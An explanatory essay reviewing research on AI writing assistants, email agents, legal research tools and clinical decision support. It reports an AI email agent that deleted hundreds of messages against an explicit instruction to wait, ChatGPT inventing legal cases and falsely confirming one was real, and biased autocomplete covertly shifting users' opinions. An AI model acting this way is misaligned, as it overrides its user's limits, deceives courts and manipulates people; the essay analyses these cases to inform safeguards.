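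*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and others that tested some obvious explanations. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. Their views shifted less, so the information in the suggestions cannot explain all of the shift.

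The opinions of the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions also shifted. In the earlier experiment, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started out further from the assistant's position, which makes their shift harder to dismiss.

The second experiment involved 1,097 people and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had recorded each person's opinions weeks earlier, and again found that opinions shifted towards the assistant's position. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. The researchers measured it only in the short term, so nobody yet knows how long it lasts.

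These assistants were instructed to push one side, but ordinary email software presumably is not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests the influence may matter little in a banal email. For anything more important, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

Ordinary assistants still change how writers come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph giving their views. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a paragraph from one of these inputs, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. People changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and usually only slightly. They preferred it to their own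 in 63% of cases.

About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made their authors seem 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic, 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, and 3.7 points less angry. Impressions changed most for people whose own writing sounded unsure. The differences were smaller, but still present, when the AI started from the person's full paragraph.

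"Distortion" may be too harsh a word for some of these changes. Just over half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own had, and a confident person who writes hesitantly may be glad to sound confident. Making people seem more extreme, which most of them said they did not want, is harder to defend. Yet warning them about it did not reliably change how often they edited. In a further experiment, Röttger and colleagues had the AI produce several versions and chose the one whose apparent stance best matched the writer's. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but people then preferred the AI's text in 49% of cases, down from 59%. The wording that made people sound confident, which they liked, seems to be largely the same wording that made them sound more extreme.

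The participants had little at stake and were writing about politics. Someone emailing her landlord would probably read the draft more carefully. But the participants had already written their own version and could compare the draft with it, which hardly anyone does with email.

### What suggestions do to the recipient

In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) studied both sides of a conversation. They paired 438 online workers to discuss a policy issue by text message and randomly chose who would see Google's suggested replies. Nobody knew whether their partner could see the suggestions. People with the suggestions sent about 10% more messages a minute, and one message in seven was a suggested reply.

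People choose whether to use a suggestion, so comparing heavy users with light users could be misleading. The researchers therefore used the random assignment to isolate the effect of use. The more a person used suggested replies, the more cooperative her partner rated her and the closer he felt to her. But people who suspected their partners of using suggested replies rated them as less cooperative and felt less close to them, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use. These suspicions were not very accurate, as the correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22.

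An experiment suggests that AI helps, although the estimate is imprecise. The link between suspecting a partner of using AI and thinking worse of them is only a correlation. It could run the other way, because someone who finds her partner cold may decide that he must be clicking on canned replies.

In a second experiment with 291 pairs, negative suggestions made conversations about a third of a standard deviation more negative than positive suggestions did. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers looked only at messages people had typed themselves. In these conversations, suggestions changed the tone mainly because people sent them. With the opinionated assistants, people's views shifted even when they had sent none of the suggestions.

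### How much time it saves

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how AI assistance affects time spent on email. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft and 66 large firms gave a random half of 7,137 workers access to Copilot, an assistant inside Microsoft's office software. It could summarise email threads, flag messages that needed an answer and draft replies. Access to Copilot reduced the time workers spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, or about 11% of their previous average of 11.7 hours.

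Their larger figure, 3.6 hours or 31%, is for people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. This estimate rests on the assumption that the whole saving came from workers who became regular users because they had access, about 36% of those offered it (1.3 divided by 3.6). If occasional users also saved time, the true figure for regular users is lower, but the 1.3-hour figure is unaffected.

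Workers answered about as many email threads as before, and about as quickly, but did their email in fewer sittings. This gave regular users nearly four more hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour. The time saving was clearest in email. Time in meetings didn't fall, perhaps because people can change how they handle email on their own but need everyone's agreement to shorten meetings.

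The researchers could not see what the emails said. People may have sent the same number of replies in less time because they wrote faster, or because they read less carefully and sent worse answers. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though the random assignment and automatic measurement limit how much this could have biased the results. The study also predates agents that send email. Such agents could save far more time, but only for people willing to let messages go out without reading them closely.

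### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue worked on making AI systems do what people intend, as director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and it had deleted hundreds by the time she ran to the computer and killed the processes there.

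Yue said her real inbox had triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. In a long task, the user's instructions share this space with everything the agent has read, and when it fills up, the software condenses the earlier text so the work can continue. Yue said her instruction to wait was lost when this happened. She had also tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but said she might have missed one, so the cause isn't completely certain.

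If compaction caused the failure, she could learn little about the risk from weeks of success with a small inbox, which would rarely or never fill the context window and trigger compaction. She said she had made a "rookie mistake", but most people would have trusted the agent sooner.

Her instruction was also weaker than it looked. An agent combines a language model, which produces requests such as "delete these messages", with software that carries them out. Yue's instruction was part of the text the model read. While it was there, it made requests to delete less likely, but the software had no rule to block them. The "needs approval" setting for Claude's email actions is such a rule. The software holds back the action until the user agrees, and the setting stays in place even if compaction removes text from the conversation.

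The same difference affects stopping an agent. A "stop" message works only if the model processes it and responds as intended, whereas killing the process works regardless of the model's output. An agent that can act while its owner is out therefore needs a remote stop control that acts directly on the software.

Afterwards, OpenClaw apologised and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring explicit approval before it acted. A saved rule may last longer than a sentence in a chat, but it is still text for the model to read. It would have been safer to block deletion altogether and have the agent label messages as worthless, leaving Yue to delete them.

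Software permissions are also limited, because they can separate reading from deleting but not a wise deletion from a foolish one. Anthropic's Auto mode tries to make the second distinction by checking each action. The software blocks any action the check flags, but the check can be wrong.

### Answering a message nobody has read

If Yue's agent had been answering emails instead of deleting them, something could still have gone wrong even if it had written exactly what she would have written, because recipients usually infer more from a reply than it states. If someone emails the building manager about a cracked step and gets back "Thanks, I'll see to it", they assume that he knows about the step and has promised to have it repaired. If an agent sent the reply and he never saw the message, he knows nothing about the step. No reply would have been safer, because the person has now stopped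 worrying and won't remind him.

For many messages this hardly matters. An agent that can see a calendar can tell as reliably as the calendar's owner whether Tuesday at three is free. Employers have also long had secretaries answer letters for them. But a good secretary would tell the manager what she had done, and she often signed the letter herself, so the recipient knew who had dealt with it. An agent can do both if someone sets it up that way. If it doesn't report back, the manager may also not know about promises that other people are relying on.

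Condolences and apologies are different because the effort is part of the message. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, finds that people often see a message as less sincere if they believe AI helped write it, particularly in emotional situations. They seem to object more to the sender outsourcing the effort than to the AI itself. This gives senders a reason to hide their use of an agent, and makes it worse if the recipient finds out.

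People already let AI read their email for them. In TechRadar's *I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went*, the writer let ChatGPT watch an inbox and stopped checking it. If enough people do this and let agents answer as well, a reply will no longer be good evidence that anyone has read the original message. This will also affect people who do read their email, because their replies will look the same as an agent's. Someone reporting a cracked step will have to phone to be sure a person knows about it. A line such as "Sent by an assistant; Maria has not seen this yet" would distinguish agents' replies from people's. The label would do little harm in a reply about whether Tuesday is free, but it would be terrible in a condolence letter, which Maria should write herself.

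## Choosing legal precedents

Suppose a tenant reports a cracked step, and an AI agent replies by email, promising to have it repaired. No person reads the report. A visitor then falls on the step and sues the landlord, who is liable only if he knew about it. Her lawyer looks for precedents, earlier rulings that a court must follow or may find persuasive.

One line of rulings treats whatever an employee learns at work as known to the employer. Another holds that a landlord has not been informed of anything in a letter that was lost in the post. None of these rulings involves an AI agent, so a lawyer who wants to show that a user knew what their agent learned has to argue that the agent is more like the employee than the lost letter.

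To make that argument, she has to find candidate cases, check that they exist and have not been overturned, judge how similar their facts are to hers, and decide which line of cases to argue from. The finding and checking mostly have right answers, but similarity is a judgment call because it depends on the argument. For example, a ruling about a hotel receptionist who forgot to pass on a message may be closer to her case than one about a broken staircase.

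Search software influences that judgment through the order in which it lists rulings. If the lawyer searches for landlords, steps and notice, the staircase rulings will probably come first and the one about the receptionist far down the list, if it appears at all. A lawyer who reads only the first page will base her argument on the staircase rulings. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, make a similar point about judges, whose use of AI output depends on how the software displays it.

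A ranked list at least shows that other cases exist further down. An AI-written brief contains only the cases it relies on, and the AI has also chosen which argument to make. The lawyer can check every citation in the brief without learning that the receptionist case exists.

Agents can also show lawyers where they have a choice of precedents. Whiston (2026), in *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*, suggests asking an agent to find and summarise every "circuit split" on a legal doctrine, meaning every point on which federal appeals courts disagree. The lawyer still has to choose which side to follow.

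### Mata v. Avianca

Courts first had to deal with the cruder problem of cases that did not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata sued an airline, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on an international flight. His lawyers needed federal precedents to oppose Avianca's motion to dismiss. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so one of them asked ChatGPT.

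The resulting brief cited at least six invented decisions, complete with quotations. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. A colleague then signed the brief without reading the cases. When the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by the brief and submitted supposed copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written.

A language model can easily produce a realistic citation to a case that doesn't exist, because citations follow a rigid format. Asking the same model to confirm that the case exists is hardly an independent check.

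In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Castel (2023) saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. He objected that the lawyers had not checked the output and, above all, that they had defended the fake cases after others questioned them.

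Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now tracks such cases. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports.

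The number of new cases appears to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also told Robert that there aren't many cases, all things considered.

The real decline is probably smaller than it appears in these figures. The database listed 1,455 cases in mid-May, so it grew by 879 in about six months. Going by the quarterly counts, only about 700 of those were new decisions, so Charlotin must still be finding older ones, and the latest counts are likely to rise. He also can't count fakes that no court noticed.

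Someone can now cite an invented case without setting out to use AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited one in the High Court in England. The Guardian understood that the invented case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's list of suspected and confirmed British cases of AI hallucination had reached 100 a few days earlier.

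### Real cases, badly chosen

Hicks distinguishes four kinds of mistake and identifies what can catch each one. The last column, added here, shows whether the other side has a reason to point the mistake out.

| Mistake | What catches it | Would an opponent point it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free citation search | Yes |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Reading the case | Yes |
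| A later ruling has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated it | Yes |
| The argument is weak, or concedes too much | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No, because it helps them |

The first mistake is now very easy to catch. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers a tool that can check all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in its database. The search is worthwhile for practically any brief. If a citation has no match, the case may still exist but be missing from the database, and looking it up elsewhere doesn't take long.

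Reading the cases takes more effort, and people may try to avoid it even after someone has found the error. In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants complained that a brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer admitted that he had revised it with AI and filed a corrected version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

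The fourth mistake is the hardest to notice. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Every case in such a brief can be real and accurately described, so the lawyer has to think of the missing argument to see what is wrong.

Court rules mostly address the easier checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule makes sense because a court can enforce it without deciding which argument would have been best. But a lawyer could comply fully and still leave the choice of argument to the AI.

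### Tests of legal research tools

Legal publishers now sell tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of legal documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. This makes the model much less likely to invent a case, though it can still misread a real one.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI legal research tools in 2024 with more than 200 legal questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of its answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4, a general-purpose model. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so these are not rates of invented cases. The rates also predate updates to these products.

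A year later, AI products outscored lawyers in Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which put 200 research questions to ChatGPT, three specialist tools and a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. According to Mondaq, the lawyers took about 25 minutes per question and the AI tools less than five.

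The lawyers' score may slightly understate the quality of their work. They tended to give short answers, which lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer, but fewer of their answers scored zero. They also did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, particularly those that required context or weighing up sources. The comparison could favour the AI products, because companies could withdraw theirs before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent.

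More importantly for choosing precedents, the questions specified which jurisdiction's law to search, and none required participants to find sources for a particular argument. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can answer questions like "What is the rule on notice to landlords?" but weaker evidence that it can choose between the receptionist and staircase cases.

Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, updated on 19 November 2026, is one of the newest tests of legal agents. It uses 120 tasks from Harvey, in which an agent works through files and produces legal documents. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27% of the tasks. Even a small chance of missing each criterion adds up over a whole task. If a task had 35 independent criteria, an agent with a 96.3% chance of meeting each one would meet them all about 27% of the time.

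A lawyer supervising this agent would receive work that was nearly all correct, but about three files out of four would contain at least one error, with no indication of where. She might have to check everything to find one mistake, which could be trivial or could lose the case. The test didn't measure how well agents search for precedents, because they had no internet access. Two other AI models graded the work.

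Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw bench* covers case-law research, using problems Harvey chose because leading models could not solve them even with web search. They therefore show that such problems exist, but not how often a lawyer would encounter one.

### A trial with law students

These tests compare AI with people, but lawyers usually work with AI. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial of how much this helps. They asked 127 law students to complete six tasks, such as drafting a contract, writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, and two with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources.

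Both tools improved the quality of the work. According to a summary by Best of AI, o1-preview raised quality by 10% to 28% and productivity by 34% to 140%, depending on the task, and Vincent raised productivity by 38% to 115%. The summary also reports that accuracy was inconsistent in legal research, the part of the work closest to choosing precedents.

The tools differed more in the errors they introduced. Work done with o1-preview was deeper but contained more hallucinations, while students using Vincent produced about as many as students without AI. vLex, which sells Vincent, said in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that the tool hallucinated even less than the students did. Either way, access to real sources seems to have prevented most of the extra errors, and combining this access with o1-preview's reasoning might have kept the benefits of both.

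In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, Schwarcz argues that what matters is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That is the right question for a firm deciding whether to buy the software. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the students improved the AI's work, passed it on unchanged, or made it worse, as many of the teams that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed did.

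The trial also didn't test what the students could do afterwards without AI. That matters because junior lawyers learn which cases are useful partly by reading many that aren't. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (students working at law firms over the summer) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If they stop reading the useless cases, firms may need another way to teach them which cases are useful.

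### Judges who signed AI errors

Opposing lawyers usually look for mistakes in each other's briefs, but nobody has the same chance to correct a judge's ruling before she issues it. In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings that contained AI errors, and withdrew them after litigants complained.

Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey issued a ruling in a securities case on 30 June. Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists the defence lawyers' complaints that the ruling attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making, included quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of some of those cases. Three weeks later, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. He soon replaced it, at first referring only to "clerical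 errors".

Neals said an intern had used AI, and Wingate said a law clerk had. According to Fox News, the clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together information from the case file. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that neither ruling went through the usual review in the judge's chambers. Both judges had formal authority and had signed the rulings, as The Washington Times (2025) notes, but their signatures did not mean anyone had checked the text.

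Neals banned AI from research and drafting in his chambers. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that some other judges and law professors thought this was the wrong lesson. They have a point, because skipping review would also let a clerk's own mistakes through. But a busy judge has less reason to suspect that a draft full of fluent quotations needs review.

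Grassley argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. Judges' errors are also more worrying because later courts, which don't usually rely on lawyers' briefs, may rely on a ruling, including anything it misstates about earlier cases.

### Precedent and sympathy

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested whether an AI system deciding a case itself would follow precedent more faithfully than a person. The study gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, repeating an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

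Posner and Saran found that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had responded the same way, but professional judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a "formalist judge", meaning one that applies the rules regardless of sympathy for the parties.

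Most people would not want a verdict to depend on how likeable the defendant is, which is a reason to think the AI was the better judge. But experience may have taught the human judges to notice when a rule leads to an unjust result, or it may just have made them more comfortable following their feelings. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Posner and Saran favour the human judges, and conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judging without trying to replicate it.

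The experiment also covers only one case and a model that is now well out of date. The researchers supplied the relevant precedent, so GPT-4o had to decide how much weight to give it but not which precedent to use. A formalist judge is most useful when everyone agrees which rule applies. A court can't use formalism to decide whether to treat an AI agent as an employee or a lost letter, because either choice would follow a precedent.

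### An arbitrator that drafts the award

AI already drafts decisions in private disputes. The American Arbitration Association, which runs a large system for settling disputes outside court, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It began with two-party construction disputes decided only on documents, and both parties must agree to use it.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a process in which the parties submit their claims and evidence, then confirm that the AI has summarised them correctly. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award (the decision), with citations to the documents. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis and the draft, revises them if needed, and issues the final award.

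Having the parties check the AI's summaries is a clever use of their knowledge, since each side knows what it argued and has every reason to complain if the AI missed something. But they do this before the AI drafts the award, so only the human arbitrator checks how the AI decided the case.

How much the arbitrator's review adds depends on whether she starts with the documents or the AI's draft. If she reads the documents and forms a view first, the draft serves as advice. If she starts with the draft and follows its citations, she can catch an invoice the AI misread, but she is less likely to notice an important letter the draft never mentions. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, says the human arbitrator edits and challenges the draft before signing, but nothing in the list of steps guarantees that she will challenge it.

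The American Arbitration Association (2025) claims in a fact sheet cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%. Some of the savings presumably come from arbitrators doing less of the work. It would help to know how often arbitrators change the outcome the AI proposed, but even a very low rate would be ambiguous, since they might approve nearly everything because the drafts are good or because they have stopped checking them. The association could find out by giving some arbitrators the documents without the draft and comparing the results.

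According to Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, the system's developers trained it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. When a judge relies on a precedent, she names it, and the losing side can argue that the facts of that case were different. A party can't challenge the influence of an award used in the AI's training this way, because nobody can say which award influenced the decision.

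### Who should choose the authority

The best argument for letting AI choose precedents is that many people have no lawyer to do it. Hicks notes that people who represent themselves often turn to AI for this reason. A tenant facing eviction without a lawyer would otherwise have to do the research alone, so a tool that takes a few minutes to answer research questions as well as a lawyer would could help her a great deal.

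The risk is visible in the database, where people representing themselves account for most of the cases. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites a New York judge who warned that invented cases also waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. Free citation searches can prevent much of this, and AI tools could run them automatically. The tenant's bigger problem is that she may not recognise a weak argument, and her landlord's lawyer won't point it out. The tests and the trial described here used lawyers and law students, so they don't show how much AI helps someone with no legal training.

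Castel accepted in his ruling that good lawyers get help from junior colleagues, students and research databases, so lawyers can't object to delegation as such. A lawyer can reasonably let an AI system find cases, as long as someone checks them. Choosing the argument is different because it depends on what the client wants. The visitor who fell on the step might prefer a quick settlement to a landmark ruling, or she might care most about getting the step repaired. The AI can take her wishes into account only if someone asks her and gives it the answer.

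The lawyer can keep that choice without doing all the research herself. Before asking the AI for a brief, she could ask it for the strongest case on each side and the best reply to each, and then decide which line to take. She would save less time this way, but she could compare the finished brief with the arguments she had already seen, which she couldn't do if she saw only the brief.

Judges have a stronger reason to make the choice themselves. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the hope of some judges and scholars that language models could make rulings more objective by providing evidence of what legal texts mean. An article in Lawfare argues that this hope rests on a misunderstanding of both AI and constitutional interpretation. One could reply that human judges aren't objective either, and that GPT-4o at least ignored how sympathetic the defendant was. But ignoring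 sympathy reflects a view about how to judge, and a judge who takes that view can defend it in her ruling, where a higher court can reject it.

The choice of precedents matters little when they all agree, and an AI draft that a clerk has checked may then be adequate. It matters much more when they conflict, because the court's choice can decide later cases too. If a court rules that a landlord's AI agent is like an employee, other landlords may become liable for reports they have never read. A judge should know that she is making that choice, but she may not realize it if the draft cites only the cases about employees.

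## Treatment advice given to doctors

A doctor who reads an AI's treatment plan before she examines the patient is in much the same position as a judge who starts from a draft ruling. Even if everything in the plan is correct, it can stop her from thinking of an alternative. But doctors can also receive AI advice in ways that let them think first.

| How the advice arrives | What the doctor does before seeing it | What she could still miss |
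|---|---|---|
| On request | Notices a doubt and puts it into words | A problem she never suspected |
| As an automatic alert | Makes her own plan | A problem too minor to trigger the alert, or one the AI also misses |
| As a draft plan | Perhaps only opens the record | An option the draft leaves out |

When a doctor asks an AI for advice, she decides how to frame the problem, but if she is confidently wrong, she has no reason to ask. An alert can catch her mistake even if she has no doubts. Of the three forms of advice, a draft treatment plan saves her the most work and has the most influence on which treatments she considers.

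### From GPT-4 to newer models

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested whether being able to ask GPT-4 for advice helped doctors with difficult cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

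The doctors may have received different advice from what GPT-4 produced when tested alone, so they didn't necessarily waste good advice. Goh and colleagues had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own, and 16 of the 25 with access had previously used the model less than once a month or never. The scoring also rewarded complete lists of findings, which a language model can produce quickly. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations for the gap. Goh and colleagues warned against using the result to justify diagnosis without doctors, since people had already examined the patients and summarised the cases.

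Their second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), covered decisions about what to do next, such as which test to order or whether to treat at all. This time GPT-4 helped. Of the 92 doctors, those who used it scored an average of 43.0% and those who didn't scored 35.7%, though the first group spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it. The low scores don't mean the answers were bad, because the marking scheme gave points for every reasonable idea. It took no points away for wrong ideas, which may have favoured the longer answers that people write with a chatbot's help.

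GPT-4 is outdated, but newer trials show a similar pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. However, doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their minds. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. By the published counts, the AI alone was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors caught 31 of its 92 errors, but gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the cases it got right. In the earlier cost model, $q$ was therefore 34%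 and $f$ was 10%. To beat the AI alone, the doctors would have had to catch many more of its errors or reject far fewer of its correct answers.

Doctors can contribute more where the AI is weaker. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that recommends fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, the system's choices looked better overall than the original clinicians' choices, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases. The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care doctors and had five experts rate every possible treatment.

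Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Some seem to have started from a poor recommendation and moved to a better treatment close to it, for example one with slightly more fluid. One said the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". But the doctors also chose the exact treatment recommended more often than unaided doctors did. This increase was about as large when the advice was poor as when it was good, which suggests that some of them were deferring to the AI.

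Showing doctors several options didn't help. They chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time when shown two or three treatments to consider, 42.9% when shown treatments to avoid, and 47.1% without AI. None of the three advice formats, including the single recommendation, differed significantly from no AI, but the single recommendation did significantly better than the list of treatments to avoid. This weakens the case for replacing recommendations with lists of options to protect doctors' judgment.

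### An alert that waits for a mistake

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried giving clinicians AI advice both on request and through alerts. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not doctors. The first version of its tool, AI Consult, gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Penda found that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

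In the second version, a language model checks the clinician's notes in the background as she finishes each part. A green tick means the model has found no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that she can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts her, and she must acknowledge it before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her plan.

A doctor makes more of the decision herself when the AI objects to her plan than when it drafts one for her, because she has already taken the history, considered the possible causes and chosen a treatment. She can also compare the AI's reason for objecting with her own reason for choosing the treatment, which is hard if she never had one.

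*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version across 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the notes. The random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have affected the result.

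During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians without it, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't show. Penda then began coaching clinicians and telling each one how her rate of unresolved alerts compared with her colleagues'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20% in the group with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

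The ranking makes the alert less like advice, because a clinician who knows that her employer counts the alerts she rejects has a reason to change her plan even when she thinks it is right. The people who decide what triggers a red alert therefore gain some authority over treatment. At Penda, the clinical quality team made a missing temperature or blood pressure reading a red alert, but relaxed the rules on incomplete histories because following them would have changed the clinics' work too much.

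Clinicians also shouldn't treat a green tick as approval. The independent doctors found treatment errors in 68% of the visits that ended with a red alert for treatment, which supports taking those alerts seriously, but also in 34% of those with a green tick. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

### Better notes and healthier patients

In follow-up calls for the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

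*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda, with health as its main outcome. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others.

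This rules out a large short-term benefit, but not a modest one. Treatment rarely failed at Penda in either group, which left little room for improvement, and two weeks is too short to see the effects of some diagnoses. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinician described a child she would have sent home if she hadn't had the tool. A specialist confirmed that the child had a condition that might need surgery. The trial's main outcome may not capture much of the benefit of catching a case like that.

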